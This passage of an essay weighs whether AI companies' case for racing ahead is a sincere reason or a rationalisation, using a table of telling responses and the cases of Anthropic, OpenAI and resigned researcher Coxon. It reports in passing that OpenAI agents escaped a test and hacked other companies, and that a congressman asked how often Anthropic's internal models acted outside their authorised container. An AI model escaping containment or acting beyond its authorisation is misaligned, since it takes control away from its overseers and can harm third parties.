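| What happens | If the argument is a reason | If it is a rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
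| A rival becomes more careful | The company slows down too | It finds a different rival to fear |
| The company gets well ahead | It spends some of its lead on safety | It goes just as fast |
| Its tests find something alarming | It stops, under conditions it announced beforehand | It changes the conditions |
| Lawmakers propose strict rules for everyone | It supports them even if they cost it money | It supports only the rules that hurt its rivals more |
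| Outsiders ask about an accident | It tells them what happened | It tells them as little as it can |

After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and hacked other companies, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and Nolan reports that Anthropic took similar steps. Pausing is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than signing a statement. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. It may have fixed the problem by then, but outsiders had no good way to check.

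Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. This is fairly strong evidence in the company's favour because he had just resigned in protest, though he had worked there for only four months. He expected pressure to race would eventually make the company cut corners. He also described "maybe excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, people there were starting to overstate the second premise because they needed it.

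Anthropic's answers to outsiders have been less reassuring. Congressman Greg Casar asked the company about several incidents involving its models, then complained to Amodei that it had released no logs and had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). One question was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. A company may have security reasons for keeping logs private, but a count seems less likely to help an attacker.

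According to paddo, Amodei responded that he mostly agreed with Coxon and then set out a plan for continuing the work. He would have done the same whether he sincerely accepted all five premises or had found a comfortable way to agree with his critics. His endorsement of the July letter doesn't show which is true either, because the letter was a request for tools that companies might use later and required no sacrifice from them at the time.

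The argument is also stronger for some individuals than for others. If Hubinger left, Anthropic might replace him with someone worse at alignment, so he has a decent case for staying. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and if a less careful replacement does that job a little worse, the race may even slow slightly. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and those who train the models have the weakest grounds for saying yes.

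Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany no longer had a bomb project to beat. A company researcher who says she stays because rivals are less careful could write down now what news about those rivals would make her leave, and show the note to a friend who will remember it.
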